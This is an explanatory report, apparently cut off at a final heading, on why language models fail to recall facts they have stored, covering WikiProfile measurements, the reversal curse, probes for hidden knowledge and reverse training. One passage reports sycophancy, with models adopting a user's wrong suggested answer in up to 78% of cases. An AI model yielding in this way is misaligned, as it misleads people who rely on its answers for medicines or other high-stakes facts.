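# Context-sensitive factual recall and trust in language models for high-stakes information

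## How a language model stores, recalls and recognises facts

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. People ask them questions they once would have taken to a search engine, a reference book or a pharmacist, and the model often answers from what it learned in training, without looking anything up. What a model can produce this way is called its parametric knowledge. A model may state a fact correctly when the question resembles the text it learned the fact from, but get it wrong when the question frames the fact differently. How often this happens matters to anyone who asks a model about a medicine or a poison.

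In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that can say the rock band Oasis played its first show at the Boardwalk club in Manchester, yet fails when asked which famous band played its first show there. An ordinary accuracy test records the wrong answer but not its cause. The model may never have stored the fact (the title's "empty shelf"), or it may have stored the fact but failed to recall it in response to that question (the "lost key").

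### From question to answer

A language model contains a network of simple processing units, and numbers called weights set the strength of the connections between them. Training repeatedly adjusts these weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides training into pre-training, in which the model processes billions or trillions of examples and acquires a broad base of information, and post-training, which refines it for use, for instance by rewarding good answers. Nobody enters facts into a table, so whatever the model retains from a sentence about Oasis is stored as a change in its weights.

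Researchers have nevertheless often treated language models as knowledge bases that one can query for facts. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) lists earlier findings that conflict with this view: rewording a question can change the answer, a model trained on "A is B" often cannot produce "B is A", and editing a stored fact often fails to change the model's answers to related questions.

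A model's input is its prompt, which may be a question alone or a question preceded by a page of text and remarks from the user. A cue is anything in the prompt that could lead the model to recall a fact, such as the wording or direction of the question, the surrounding text, or signs of who is asking. Many products fetch documents and add them to the prompt before the model answers, a step called retrieval. A closed-book question is one the model must answer from its weights alone.

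The model then generates the answer one word or part of a word at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. This random draw, called sampling, means the same prompt can produce different answers.

Some models also write out working text before they give a final answer, which is called "thinking" in a purely technical sense. The *International AI Safety Report* illustrates this with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it drowns. A model without thinking answered "sugar cube" and defended that answer. A model with thinking first went through the lines, considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settled on a coffee bean. Users can get a similar effect from some other models by asking them to write out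 their steps.

### Encoding, recall and recognition

Calderon and colleagues treat a fact as a statement that links two entities in the order the source text names them. If an article names Oasis first and the Boardwalk second, "Where did Oasis play their first show?" is a direct question because it asks for the entity named second. "Which band played its first show at the Boardwalk?" is a reverse question because it asks for the entity named first. The labels depend only on this order, so they would swap if the article named the Boardwalk first.

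A model *encodes* the Oasis fact if it can reproduce the fact in a context like the one where it learned it, for example by continuing the article from its opening. It *recalls* the fact if it produces it in answer to a question that does not include the answer. *Empty shelves or lost keys?* (Calderon and Yona, 2026), a plain-language account of the same research, describes recall as retrieving an encoded fact without external cues, which is a little too strong because every question contains some cue. A recall question leaves out the fact's original context and the answer.

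*Recognition* is easier than recall. The model sees the correct answer among alternatives, such as Oasis in a list of four bands, and only has to pick it. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) test recognition with yes-or-no questions such as "Is Paris the capital of France?" and recall with open questions such as "What is the capital of France?" They taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and in every model family the models could recognise a fact before they could produce it. A good score on a multiple-choice test therefore does not establish that the model would have come up with the answers unaided. Some correct answers may also be lucky guesses, which succeed one time in four with four options and half the time with yes-or-no questions.

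### When a fact counts as encoded, and when as known

To turn these notions into measurements, Calderon and colleagues built a test set called WikiProfile from Wikipedia articles. It holds 2,150 facts with ten tasks for each. One of the articles is about the Scottish band Love and Money, which the bassist Bobby Paterson formed with three former members of another band, Friends Again. Two of the ten tasks test encoding, and both are heavily cued:

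- The model receives the article's text up to the point just before Paterson's name and has to complete the sentence.
- The model receives the same text with a question in place of the last sentence, asking for the name of the bassist.

The second task is included because post-training teaches models to answer questions, and a model trained this way may continue an unfinished article sensibly without mentioning Paterson.

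Four more tasks are closed-book questions, two direct ("Who was the bassist?") and two reverse ("Which band did Paterson form with the three?"). In each pair, one question stays close to the article's wording and the other is phrased conversationally. The remaining four tasks repeat these questions as multiple choice to test recognition.

The model answers every question eight times, and a second language model grades the answers against the correct one. If *c* is the number of correct answers to question *q* and *i* the number of incorrect ones, the grade of the question is

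*g(q) = c / (c + i)*.

Answers that are only partly right, or that make no attempt, drop out of the count. With three correct answers, one incorrect, two partly right and two refusals, the grade is 3/4. A model passes a question if the grade is above 0.5, in other words if it is right more often than wrong. The two definitions follow:

- A model **encodes** a fact if *g(q)* > 0.5 for **at least one** of the two encoding tasks.
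- A model **knows** a fact if *g(q)* > 0.5 for **all four** closed-book questions.

Encoding requires success in only one setting because a model that can reproduce a fact without being given the answer must have stored it, even if it fails in other settings. Knowing requires success in all settings because it is a claim about robustness. We would hesitate to say that a person knows where Oasis first played if she could tell us only when we phrased the question in one particular way, and the definition holds a model to the same standard. Calderon and colleagues test encoding with thinking switched off, because a model that thinks might work the answer out from other facts. They test knowing both with and without thinking.

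The choice is reasonable, but the definitions themselves create some of the gap between the share of facts a model encodes and the share it knows. If a model passed each task with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others, it would count as encoding 99% of facts but knowing only 66%, even though no task was harder than any other. Tasks about the same fact are not independent, so the real effect is smaller. Even so, comparisons between single kinds of question, such as direct and reverse questions, are better evidence that recall itself is at fault.

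"Knows" is also weaker than it sounds. Five right answers out of eight are enough for a model to count as knowing a fact, so it can know a fact in this sense and still answer wrongly three times in eight. Calderon and colleagues repeated their analysis with other thresholds, up to 0.99, and their main conclusions held. The stricter thresholds are more relevant to a person who asks once and acts on the reply.

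### Five profiles of a fact

Put together, the tests sort each fact, for a given model, into one of five profiles.

| Profile | Encoded? | Known without thinking? | Known with thinking? | The Oasis fact as illustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not encoded | No | No | No | The model cannot complete the article and cannot answer the questions |
| Encoded but not recalled | Yes | No | No | It completes the article, but fails on which band first played at the Boardwalk, even after thinking |
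| Directly recalled | Yes | Yes | Not required | It answers in both directions at once |
| Recalled only with thinking | Yes | No | Yes | It first writes down what it has on the band's early days in Manchester, and the name of the club follows |
| Inferred without encoding | No | No | Yes | It reasons that Oasis came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk put on new bands there |

An inferred answer may be correct, but Calderon and colleagues regard this profile as the less reliable one because the answer can be an educated guess. The profile may also include facts that the model encodes but the two encoding tasks missed. A sixth combination, in which a fact is known without thinking but not encoded, occurred in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and they attribute it to noise. The sorting does not use recognition.

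The profile "encoded but not recalled" applies both to a model that gets three of the four questions right every time and fails the fourth, and to a model that fails all four. In the strongest models that Calderon and colleagues tested, missing facts were rare and failures of recall were common.

### Other explanations for a wrong answer

Failed recall is easily confused with hallucination, among other things. Definitions of hallucination vary. The *International AI Safety Report* applies the term to inaccurate or misleading information that a system presents as fact, while *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses it for plausible falsehoods. The term is most useful as a name for any false answer, whatever the cause. For example, when Kalai and colleagues asked three popular models for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, they got three different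 titles, all wrong. It is impossible to tell from those answers whether the models had never stored the title or had stored it and failed to produce it.

In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) separated errors on facts a model has from errors on facts it lacks. They identified facts that three small open models could state consistently in reply to a plain question, then looked for errors on those facts under other prompts with the same meaning. They then altered the models' internal activity as they answered, a technique called steering, which can help only if the weights contain something to draw on. Steering removed up to 22% of the errors on facts a model had, and less than 8% of the errors on facts it lacked. This is some evidence that the distinction reflects a real difference inside the models, and not just how the questions were asked.

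A model's answers to the same question can vary because of random sampling. If it correctly names the Boardwalk in six answers out of eight and another club in the other two, it has passed the question, and the two misses are due to chance. Variation can also be a sign of guessing. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The true date is in autumn. Eight answers per question are enough to keep the overall share of passed questions steady to within about half a percentage point, according to Calderon and colleagues, but the result for any one fact is much less certain. A model that gets a question right 60% of the time would still fail an eight-answer test on it about two times in five.

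Many errors, however, persist when the model samples another answer. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) examined 81 trivia questions that Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, had answered wrongly twice in a row. Asking again in the same conversation, up to the fifth turn, corrected two of the answers, and asking in a new conversation corrected none. Such persistent errors could come from missing facts or failed recall, but are very unlikely to be due to chance.

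A model can correctly recall what its training text said and still be wrong because the fact has since changed. For example, a model whose training text ends in spring may reproduce a recommended dose that a regulator halved in summer. Calderon and colleagues kept facts that change over time out of WikiProfile, so outdated knowledge cannot explain the failures they measured, but it does complicate recognition. Davidson and colleagues replaced the answers to their invented facts and trained the models further. The models then gave the new answer when they had to produce one, but accepted both the old and new answers when asked to confirm one. A model may therefore confirm an old figure when a user asks whether it is right.

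Lastly, a model may yield to an opinion that the user has expressed, a tendency known as sycophancy. For example, a user writes, "I'm fairly sure Oasis first played at the Haçienda, is that right?", and the model agrees, although it has encoded the fact and would have named the Boardwalk in reply to a neutral question. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested this on four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic by adding a user's suggested answer to multiple-choice questions. Over a mixture of wrong and helpful suggestions, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer in 21% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 78%. There is little evidence that models yield in order to please the user: wrong suggestions had about the same effect when the models were told that the user would never see the reply, and suggestions credited to an expert or a reference work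 had more effect than the user's own. Tran likewise found that smaller models change their answers because the prompt contains a rival answer, whether or not the user says that the model is wrong. In failed recall the prompt contains too little to bring the fact out, whereas in sycophancy it contains something that displaces the fact.

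## How often models fail to recall facts they have stored

The fullest measurement of failed recall comes from WikiProfile, where Calderon and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro encode 95–98% of the facts. The two models fail to recall 26–34% of the facts without thinking and 11–12% with thinking. How well these figures generalize to other facts depends on how the researchers chose the facts and what they accepted as proof that a model had stored one.

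### Building and running the test

Calderon and colleagues wanted facts that even small models had probably been trained on, so they sampled 10,000 Wikipedia pages. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro pick out names, dates, places and other possible answers from the opening paragraphs only. An item qualified only if the text before it allowed a single answer and that answer was hard to guess. About 12,000 of 33,709 candidates passed. Gemini then wrote questions for a balanced sample of 5,000, and the researchers used Google Search to find questions that were vague or had several correct answers. They dropped any fact with even one such question. Some of the remaining questions are quite intricate, such as the one about the condition that left Erika Nordby without a heartbeat for two hours.

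About 2,200 facts remained. The researchers checked by hand the 237 facts on which four strong models had all failed at least one question, and removed 43 of them as faulty. They also checked 50 facts that three of the four models had got wrong, and found errors in three of those facts. Faulty questions therefore probably caused a few of the failures reported below, but far too few to explain the results.

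All 13 models are from Google or OpenAI. Each performed the ten tasks eight times per fact with thinking and eight times without, which produced about 4.5 million answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded them, and a second grader built on GPT-5 agreed with it on 98.2% of a sample of 4,160 answers.

### What the models store and what they recall

The table gives results for nine of the models as percentages of all facts. "Recalls" means the model encodes the fact and passes all four closed-book questions.

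| Model | Encodes | Recalls without thinking | Recalls only with thinking | Encodes but does not recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.5 | 66.4 | 13.0 | 18.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 63.8 | 23.6 | 7.4 | 32.8 |
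| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9 | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 |

GPT-5 has stored about 95 out of every 100 facts. It recalls 62 of them at once and another 21 or 22 after thinking, and it fails to recall 12. Gemini 3 Pro has stored nearly nine in ten of the facts that it does not know even with thinking. The last column makes the models look slightly better than they are, because a fact counts as known if the model passes either with or without thinking, and thinking occasionally turns a right answer into a wrong one.

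Size evidently helps recall in the four Gemma 3 models, which differ mainly in size, from 1 billion to 27 billion weights. Without thinking, the models recall 6%, 24%, 37% and 47% of the facts they encode, in order of size, so even the largest fails on more than half. The smallest model does worst even though the facts it has stored are probably the most familiar ones, which should make them easier to recall. Calderon and colleagues conclude from the same models that a larger model stores more but does not necessarily get better at recalling what it stores. The share of all tested facts that a model encodes but cannot recall does rise, from 13% in the smallest to about 32% in the largest, but a model that stores few facts has few that it can fail to recall.

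In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts that they had failed to recall directly, but helped with fewer than 20% of the facts they had not encoded. GPT-4.1 and the Gemma models have no such training, so the researchers told them to write out their steps, and the gains were smaller. With this instruction, the three larger Gemma models were more likely to answer correctly at least once in eight attempts, but less likely to answer correctly nearly every time. The loss of consistency matters more to someone who asks only once. The models trained to think improved on both measures.

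### Rare facts and reverse questions

Most models recall the popular facts they have stored more often than the rare ones. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encodes 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Without thinking, it recalls 63.3% of the rare facts it encodes and 84.6% of the popular ones. Thinking narrows this gap from about 21 percentage points to 12.5. Rarity affects recall much more than encoding in ten of the 13 models, all except the three smallest Gemma models.

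These results point to recall failures as the cause of errors on rare facts, which researchers have often attributed to models' limited capacity to store them. However, encoding is a yes-or-no measure here, and a fact that appeared a thousand times in training may be more firmly stored than one that appeared twice, even if the model can complete the article in both cases. "Stored but hard to recall" and "weakly stored" may therefore describe the same fact. A stricter threshold partly addresses this concern, since the strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts even when they had to be right at least 99% of the time on an encoding task.

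Twelve of the 13 models do worse on reverse questions than on direct ones. GPT-5 answers direct questions correctly for 82.9% of the facts it encodes, and reverse questions for 74%. The difference remains when the comparison includes facts the models have not encoded, and when each type of answer, such as people or places, is compared separately. When GPT-5 uses thinking, its gap shrinks from 9 points to 2.

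These figures also help interpret the 34% failure rate for GPT-5. The model fails on 17% of its encoded facts in the direct direction and 26% in the reverse direction, but on only about 35% in at least one direction, so it must fail in both on roughly 8%. Even without thinking, GPT-5 can recall about 92% of the facts it encodes if the question is asked in the right direction. Most failures occur in only one direction, but a user can't tell which direction will work.

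On multiple-choice questions, the disadvantage of reverse questions disappears. Nine models did better on them than on direct questions, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models have stored the link between the two items in both directions and merely fail to recall it in one. That may go too far, because a model that can only get from "Love and Money" to "Bobby Paterson" could still solve the reverse question by checking which of the listed bands leads to Paterson. Some options are also easy to eliminate. In the question about which band Paterson formed with former members of Friends Again, one of the four options is Friends Again. The multiple-choice results are therefore good evidence that the models have stored the facts, but weaker evidence that they have stored them in both directions.

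### The wording of the question

Keeping a question close to the wording of its source made no detectable difference on average, contrary to a common belief about language models. Calderon and colleagues compared the close and conversational versions of each question for 13 models, with and without thinking, on direct and reverse questions in both open and multiple-choice formats. None of these 104 tests found a significant difference.

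The result rules out the simplest explanation for failed recall, that a model needs to see the phrases it learned. But the two versions are fairly similar. The formal question about Love and Money mentions "three former members of Friends Again", and the casual one "the three guys from Friends Again". Both contain all the names a model needs. The tests provide little evidence about what happens when a user misspells a name, leaves out an identifying detail or buries the question in a long story. The researchers also applied a strict correction for running so many tests at once. If they treated the two versions as separate samples, as their description suggests, they could have missed a consistent difference of two or three percentage points.

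Two wordings can also have the same average pass rate while some facts flip between pass and fail. A model that passes 80 out of 100 facts with each wording may pass the same 80 both times, or it may pass 70 with both wordings, ten only with the formal one and ten only with the casual one. In the second case, the wording decides the outcome for 20 facts. Calderon and colleagues compared the overall distributions of passes and failures, which cannot distinguish the two cases. Simhi and colleagues provoked errors by rewording prompts, so flips do happen. Any flips in WikiProfile are already part of the 26–34%, because knowing a fact requires success with both wordings. Counting flips fact by fact would show how much rewording a question can change an individual answer. The count would have to allow for chance, because eight attempts leave some facts close to the threshold.

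### How much of the gap is failed recall

Part of the gap between encoding and knowing comes from how the two are defined. Direct questions allow a fairer comparison because they have the same answers as the encoding tasks and differ mainly in lacking the article's text. GPT-5 fails these questions for 17% of encoded facts, half the headline figure. Even 17% somewhat overstates the effect of removing the context, because the model needs only one success with the context but two without it. The gaps between rare and popular facts, and between direct and reverse questions, do not have this problem because each comparison applies the same standard to both sides.

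A more serious objection is that the encoding tasks may not measure storage at all. They give the model an average of 116 words of context, which could help it guess facts it has not stored. For example, an article that mentions a Scottish band, its city and its decade considerably narrows down the possible bassists. Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable answers, but they relied on a language model to judge which answers were guessable. Gemma 3 1B, the weakest model they tested, reproduced only 14% of the facts when given the same context, so the text does not give most of the answers away. A much stronger model would guess better, however, and WikiProfile has no control that shows how much better. One possible control would be to run the encoding tasks on articles about events that took place after a model's training ended, since any correct answers would have to be guesses.

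Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, did include a control for guessing, though with a different cue. They tested 16 open models of up to 72 billion weights on trivia and similar questions. When a model answered wrongly, they gave it the first token (word or part of a word) of the correct answer and let it continue. Among answers at least two tokens long, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors. A random first token lowered accuracy.

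Anyone who hears that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" can guess Paris. So Sok and colleagues also gave four of the models a wrong start, such as "L" for London, which the model had rated about as likely as the correct one beforehand. If the cue only narrowed the options, the models should have continued both starts with equal confidence. They continued the correct one more confidently in 60–67% of cases, compared with 50% by chance, on questions where the correct start was not even among the model's own leading candidates. The models had therefore stored something about the right answer, but the preference is modest, and the wrong start changed the model's original answer about as often as the correct one did. A cue can evidently both bring out a stored fact and make guessing easier. The same is probably true of the context in WikiProfile, so 95–98% is best read as an upper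 estimate of what the models have stored.

Some apparent failures of recall are failures to put the answer in the expected form. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) examined 300 trivia questions that a model had answered correctly before additional training and incorrectly afterwards. The grader accepted only exact matches, and in 77% of cases the problem was the format or length of the answer. Showing the model four worked examples recovered 90% of them. WikiProfile is less exposed to this problem because its grader judges answers by meaning and excludes partly right ones.

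Finally, the facts all come from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, and the researchers picked them because models were likely to have stored them. The near-perfect encoding rates therefore do not measure what share of the interactions listed in a drug's package leaflet a model has stored. Calderon and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold for other collections of text.

### Hidden knowledge

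WikiProfile infers what a model has stored from what it writes. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) instead examines models' internal activity to test whether a model contains more information about the right answer than its output reveals. The paper calls any such surplus hidden knowledge.

Their definition concerns ranking. Take a question *q*, a set of correct answers (there can be several, such as "NYC" and "New York City") and a set of plausible wrong ones. A scoring method *S* gives each answer a number, and the model's knowledge of *q* according to *S* is

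*K(q) = (pairs in which S scores the correct answer above the wrong one) / (all pairs of a correct and a wrong answer)*.

A value of 1 means every correct answer outranks every wrong one. Gekhman and colleagues compared "external" scores, such as the probability that the model would generate the answer or would call it correct when asked, with an "internal" score. The internal score came from a probe, a simple classifier they trained to tell correct answers from wrong ones using the model's internal activity. Hidden knowledge exists if the probe ranks answers better than all the external scores do.

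One of their examples is the question of which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its name with a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. The list had two correct and four wrong answers, which made eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The model's own probabilities ranked three of these pairs correctly, while the probe ranked all eight correctly. The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" highest, an answer the model never produced in 1,000 attempts.

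The researchers applied this method to about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, using three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The probe beat the best external score by 40% on average, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. This is a relative difference in *K*, like a rise from 0.5 to 0.7, not the share of facts that the models store but fail to express. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. When Gekhman and colleagues added the true answer to the list by hand, the probe ranked it above every wrong answer in 9% of all questions. Chance explains little of this, because the models gave more than 200 different answers to a typical question about a spouse.

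The probe ranks the true answer first, but ordinary users don't have a probe. Even for researchers, letting the probe choose among the 1,000 sampled answers raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32% if the true answer had always been among the samples.

Probes sometimes reveal little more than a model's outputs do. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave a very small model 1,200 logical conclusions, half of them invalid, and it called every one valid. A probe could tell them apart almost perfectly, but the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no" could do so nearly as well. The model was biased towards "yes", and correcting for this with a single number raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%. This objection has little force against Gekhman and colleagues' *Inside-Out*, which compared rankings, which a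 uniform bias cannot change, and included the model's own probability of calling an answer correct among its external scores. A second finding is more troubling. When models had to write out conclusions themselves, ten superficial features of the text, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as a probe did. *Inside-Out* has no such baseline. However, a short name offers fewer superficial clues than a paragraph of logic, and Villuri and colleagues did not test factual recall.

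It is also unclear how much of what a probe detects is specific to the model. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from a question alone whether a model would answer it correctly. Probes that read another model's internal activity generally did about as well as probes that read the model's own. On factual questions, probes that read the model's own activity had an advantage of about 5%, but only where one model was right and the other wrong. Much of what these probes detect may therefore be the question's difficulty. Difficulty cannot help a probe rank several answers to the same question, so this result is a reason for caution about probes in general more than a refutation of Gekhman and colleagues.

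Some evidence for hidden knowledge does not depend on probes. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for correct answers to one set of questions, then tested them on questions about different facts. After this training, the models correctly answered 6–13% of the questions they had got wrong in all 128 earlier attempts. Most of these models were small too, with 7 or 8 billion weights, so the evidence for deeply hidden facts comes almost entirely from models much weaker than those people now use.

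### Newer models

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published WikiProfile results for models released since GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. Calderon and colleagues' August 2026 summary repeats the original figures without adding any models, and Sok and colleagues worked with older open models. Cost is hardly the obstacle, since the full test costs about $500 for a leading model. We can't safely extrapolate from the existing results to newer models, because the share of facts that a model encodes but cannot recall even with thinking fell from 18% to 11% between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro but rose from 12% to 18% between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2.

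## Why recall depends on the question, and how training and thinking improve it

Language models recall less when a question reverses the order of the source text, when a fact is rare, and when they answer without thinking. Researchers have proposed explanations and tried remedies for each weakness, though mostly in models much smaller than the ones people consult.

### Why "A is B" does not teach "B is A"

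In pre-training, a model processes text from left to right and learns to predict each word from the words before it. With the sentence "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer", this works as follows:

1. The model receives "Tom Cruise's mother is" and computes a probability for every possible next word.
2. The training software checks how much probability went to the actual next word, "Mary".
3. It changes the weights slightly so that "Mary" becomes more probable after those words, then does the same for "Lee" and "Pfeiffer".

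When a training sentence names Tom Cruise before his mother, the model never has to predict his name from hers. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) suggests that training on such a sentence adds information about the mother to the model's internal representation of the son. Updating the representation of the mother too would make sense, but it would not help predict her name, and each training step only improves the prediction at hand.

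A true sentence can become false when reversed, as penguins are birds but not all birds are penguins. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that a fair test of reversal has to use the inverse relation, such as "son of" for "mother of", and not only swap the two names.

Berglund and colleagues tested reversal on facts that no model could have seen. They had GPT-4 invent celebrities, such as Uriah Hawthorne, the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*. For 30 of these people, every training sentence gave the name first, and for another 30 it gave the description first. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases. The researchers then fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-3 on these sentences and asked it questions in both directions.

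| Order in the training sentences | Correct on questions in the same direction | Correct on reverse questions |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is low partly because a description is harder to match word for word than a name. On reverse questions, the model gave the correct name no more probability than a random name from the set. Larger models and more data did not help, and neither did adding facts that appeared in both orders, which might have taught the model that such facts are reversible. A model can easily work out "B is A" when "A is B" is in its prompt, so the failure only affects facts it has to recall from its weights. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, likewise found that models scored almost 0% on such inverse searches, however they were prompted, even when they had stored the facts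 perfectly.

To test recall of real facts, Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 about the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It named a parent 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 child-parent pairs. Asked for the child of each parent, it succeeded for only 33% of the pairs, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as success. These percentages understate the gap, because the pairs include only parents whom GPT-4 had already named correctly. The cause is less certain than in the first experiment. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4's training text contained, and OpenAI may have trained the model to withhold information about private individuals. Such training cannot fully explain the gap, because Llama-1 models showed the same pattern without it.

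The total failure on invented facts is an extreme case, because each fact appeared in the training text in only one order. Many well-known facts appear on the web in both orders, and Calderon and colleagues found a far smaller gap on real facts. Recall is more likely to fail this way on obscure facts, which are less often stated in both orders. For example, a package leaflet names the drug and then lists its side effects, but a patient with an unexplained rash starts from the side effect.

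### What happens inside a very simple model

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, proved why forward training fails for a model with a single layer. Their model in effect keeps a table *W* of learned numbers, with a row for every possible answer and a column for every person or relation in a question. For a question about person *s* and relation *r*, the score of a candidate answer *y* is

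*score(y) = ½ W[y, s] + ½ W[y, r]*.

Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" raises the entry *W*[Bob, Alice] above the entries for other men in Alice's column. The answer to "Who is Bob's wife?" depends instead on whether *W*[Alice, Bob] exceeds *W*[Carol, Bob] and the entries for the other wives in Bob's column. No training sentence raises one of these entries above the others, so they end up equal and every wife gets the same score. This matches the finding that GPT-3 gave the right name no higher probability than a random one.

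The remedy that Ma and colleagues propose is surprisingly cheap. They add sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training text. These contain no information about who is married to whom, but they do raise the entries *W*[Alice, Alice] and *W*[Bob, Bob]. In this setting, ordinary training tends towards the table that fits all the sentences with the smallest "nuclear norm", a measure of size that is lower when rows of the table resemble each other. A simplified example with one couple, leaving out the relation term, shows the effect:

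| | Alice in the question | Bob in the question |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice as the answer** | 1 | *x* |
| **Bob as the answer** | 1 | 1 |

The training sentences require the three 1s but leave *x*, the entry for the reverse question, free. The norm of this table is √5, or about 2.24, if *x* is 0, and 2 if *x* is 1, which makes the rows match. Training therefore raises *x*, and the model learns the reverse fact without having seen it.

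The proof assumes that the model gives equal weight to the person and the relation, and represents "wife" as the exact opposite of "husband". Real models don't fit these assumptions exactly. When Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a pre-trained model with a billion parameters in this way, it answered about half of the reverse questions correctly, compared with almost none after ordinary training.

### Training on text in both directions

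A more direct remedy is to also train the model on reversed text. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, observed that GPT-4 could give the line that follows another in the US national anthem, but gave a wrong line when asked for the one before. Their method, reverse training, uses every text twice, once in its original order and once reversed. The model still predicts from left to right, but in the reversed copy the end of the sentence comes first.

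The size of the pieces being reordered matters because reversing text word by word also reverses names. In a sentence about Tom Cruise's birth, his mother's name becomes "Pfeiffer Lee Mary", and a model that learns this string cannot easily produce her name in the normal order. Golovneva and colleagues therefore kept names intact and reversed the rest of the text. In another version, they cut the text into random chunks of up to 25 tokens and reversed the order of the chunks.

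They tested both versions on invented celebrities with a 7-billion-parameter model. When the training sentences gave the name first, the model scored 0% on reverse questions after ordinary fine-tuning, 90% when names were kept intact, and 99% with random chunks. When the description came first and the model had to produce it from the name, keeping names intact raised accuracy only from 4% to 6%, while random chunks raised it to 70%. A chunk evidently has to be long enough to hold the whole answer.

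The gains on real facts were much smaller. Golovneva and colleagues pre-trained models with 1.4 billion weights and asked them to name a celebrity when given the celebrity's parent. Reverse training raised the share of correct answers from 0.9% to 3.6% on the first attempt, and from 3.9% to 10.4% when one correct answer in ten attempts was enough. These models were too small to recall many celebrity-parent pairs in either direction, so the experiment is weak evidence of how much a large model would gain.

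Reverse training also leaves less computing time for new text. With the same total computation, the model trained on random chunks used half as much text as an ordinary model and averaged 48.8% on nine general tests, while the ordinary model averaged 49.4%. An ordinary model trained only once on the same text as the random-chunk model averaged 47.5%. Reverse training is therefore most attractive where text is scarce, as it is for rare facts.

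### One stored fact or two

A model that answers questions about a fact in both directions may have learned one fact that it can use either way, or it may have stored each direction separately. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) investigated this with two kinds of two-way training. In one, a small model filled in hidden words using the text on both sides. In the other, Gemma 3 4B, which predicts from left to right, received a sentence with gaps followed by the complete sentence. On invented celebrities, the first model answered 86.4% of reverse questions correctly and the second 45.0%, while models with ordinary training scored near zero.

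Both dropped to 0% when the researchers never hid the first item in the sentence. So the models learned to reverse a fact only if training at some point required them to predict that item. The sentence "The name of Alice is Alice" also requires a model to predict Alice, but from her own name, so a model may not need practice in predicting her from her husband.

Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared internal activity when the models produced B from A and when they produced A from B, and found that the two patterns were far apart. In Gemma, a simple classifier given the difference in activity between two facts could not tell whether the second was the reverse of the first or unrelated to it. This suggests that the model had stored a fact and its reverse as separate entries. However, the comparison of distances used only 20 facts, and a simple classifier could miss a more complicated link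 between the entries.

Multiple-choice tests seem to contradict this. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned six open models on invented celebrities. After training on sentences with the name first, the models almost never produced the name when given the description, but they picked it from four options 65–78% of the time. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that models can grasp that "A is B" and "B is A" are equivalent.

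Their other results favour a simpler explanation. After training with the description first, the models could usually produce the name from the description without any options, yet did no better than guessing when they had to pick it from a list. This reverses the usual pattern, in which recognition is easier than recall. When Lin and colleagues told four of the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing, 70–100% of those facts began with a name. The models apparently started from the names in the list and tried to recall a description for each, which works only if the training text gave the name first. The same shortcut could explain the good results on reverse multiple-choice questions in WikiProfile.

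If a model stores each direction of a fact separately, correcting its entry for "the maximum dose of this drug" may not change the entry that leads from the dose back to the drug.

### Why varied training text makes facts easier to recall

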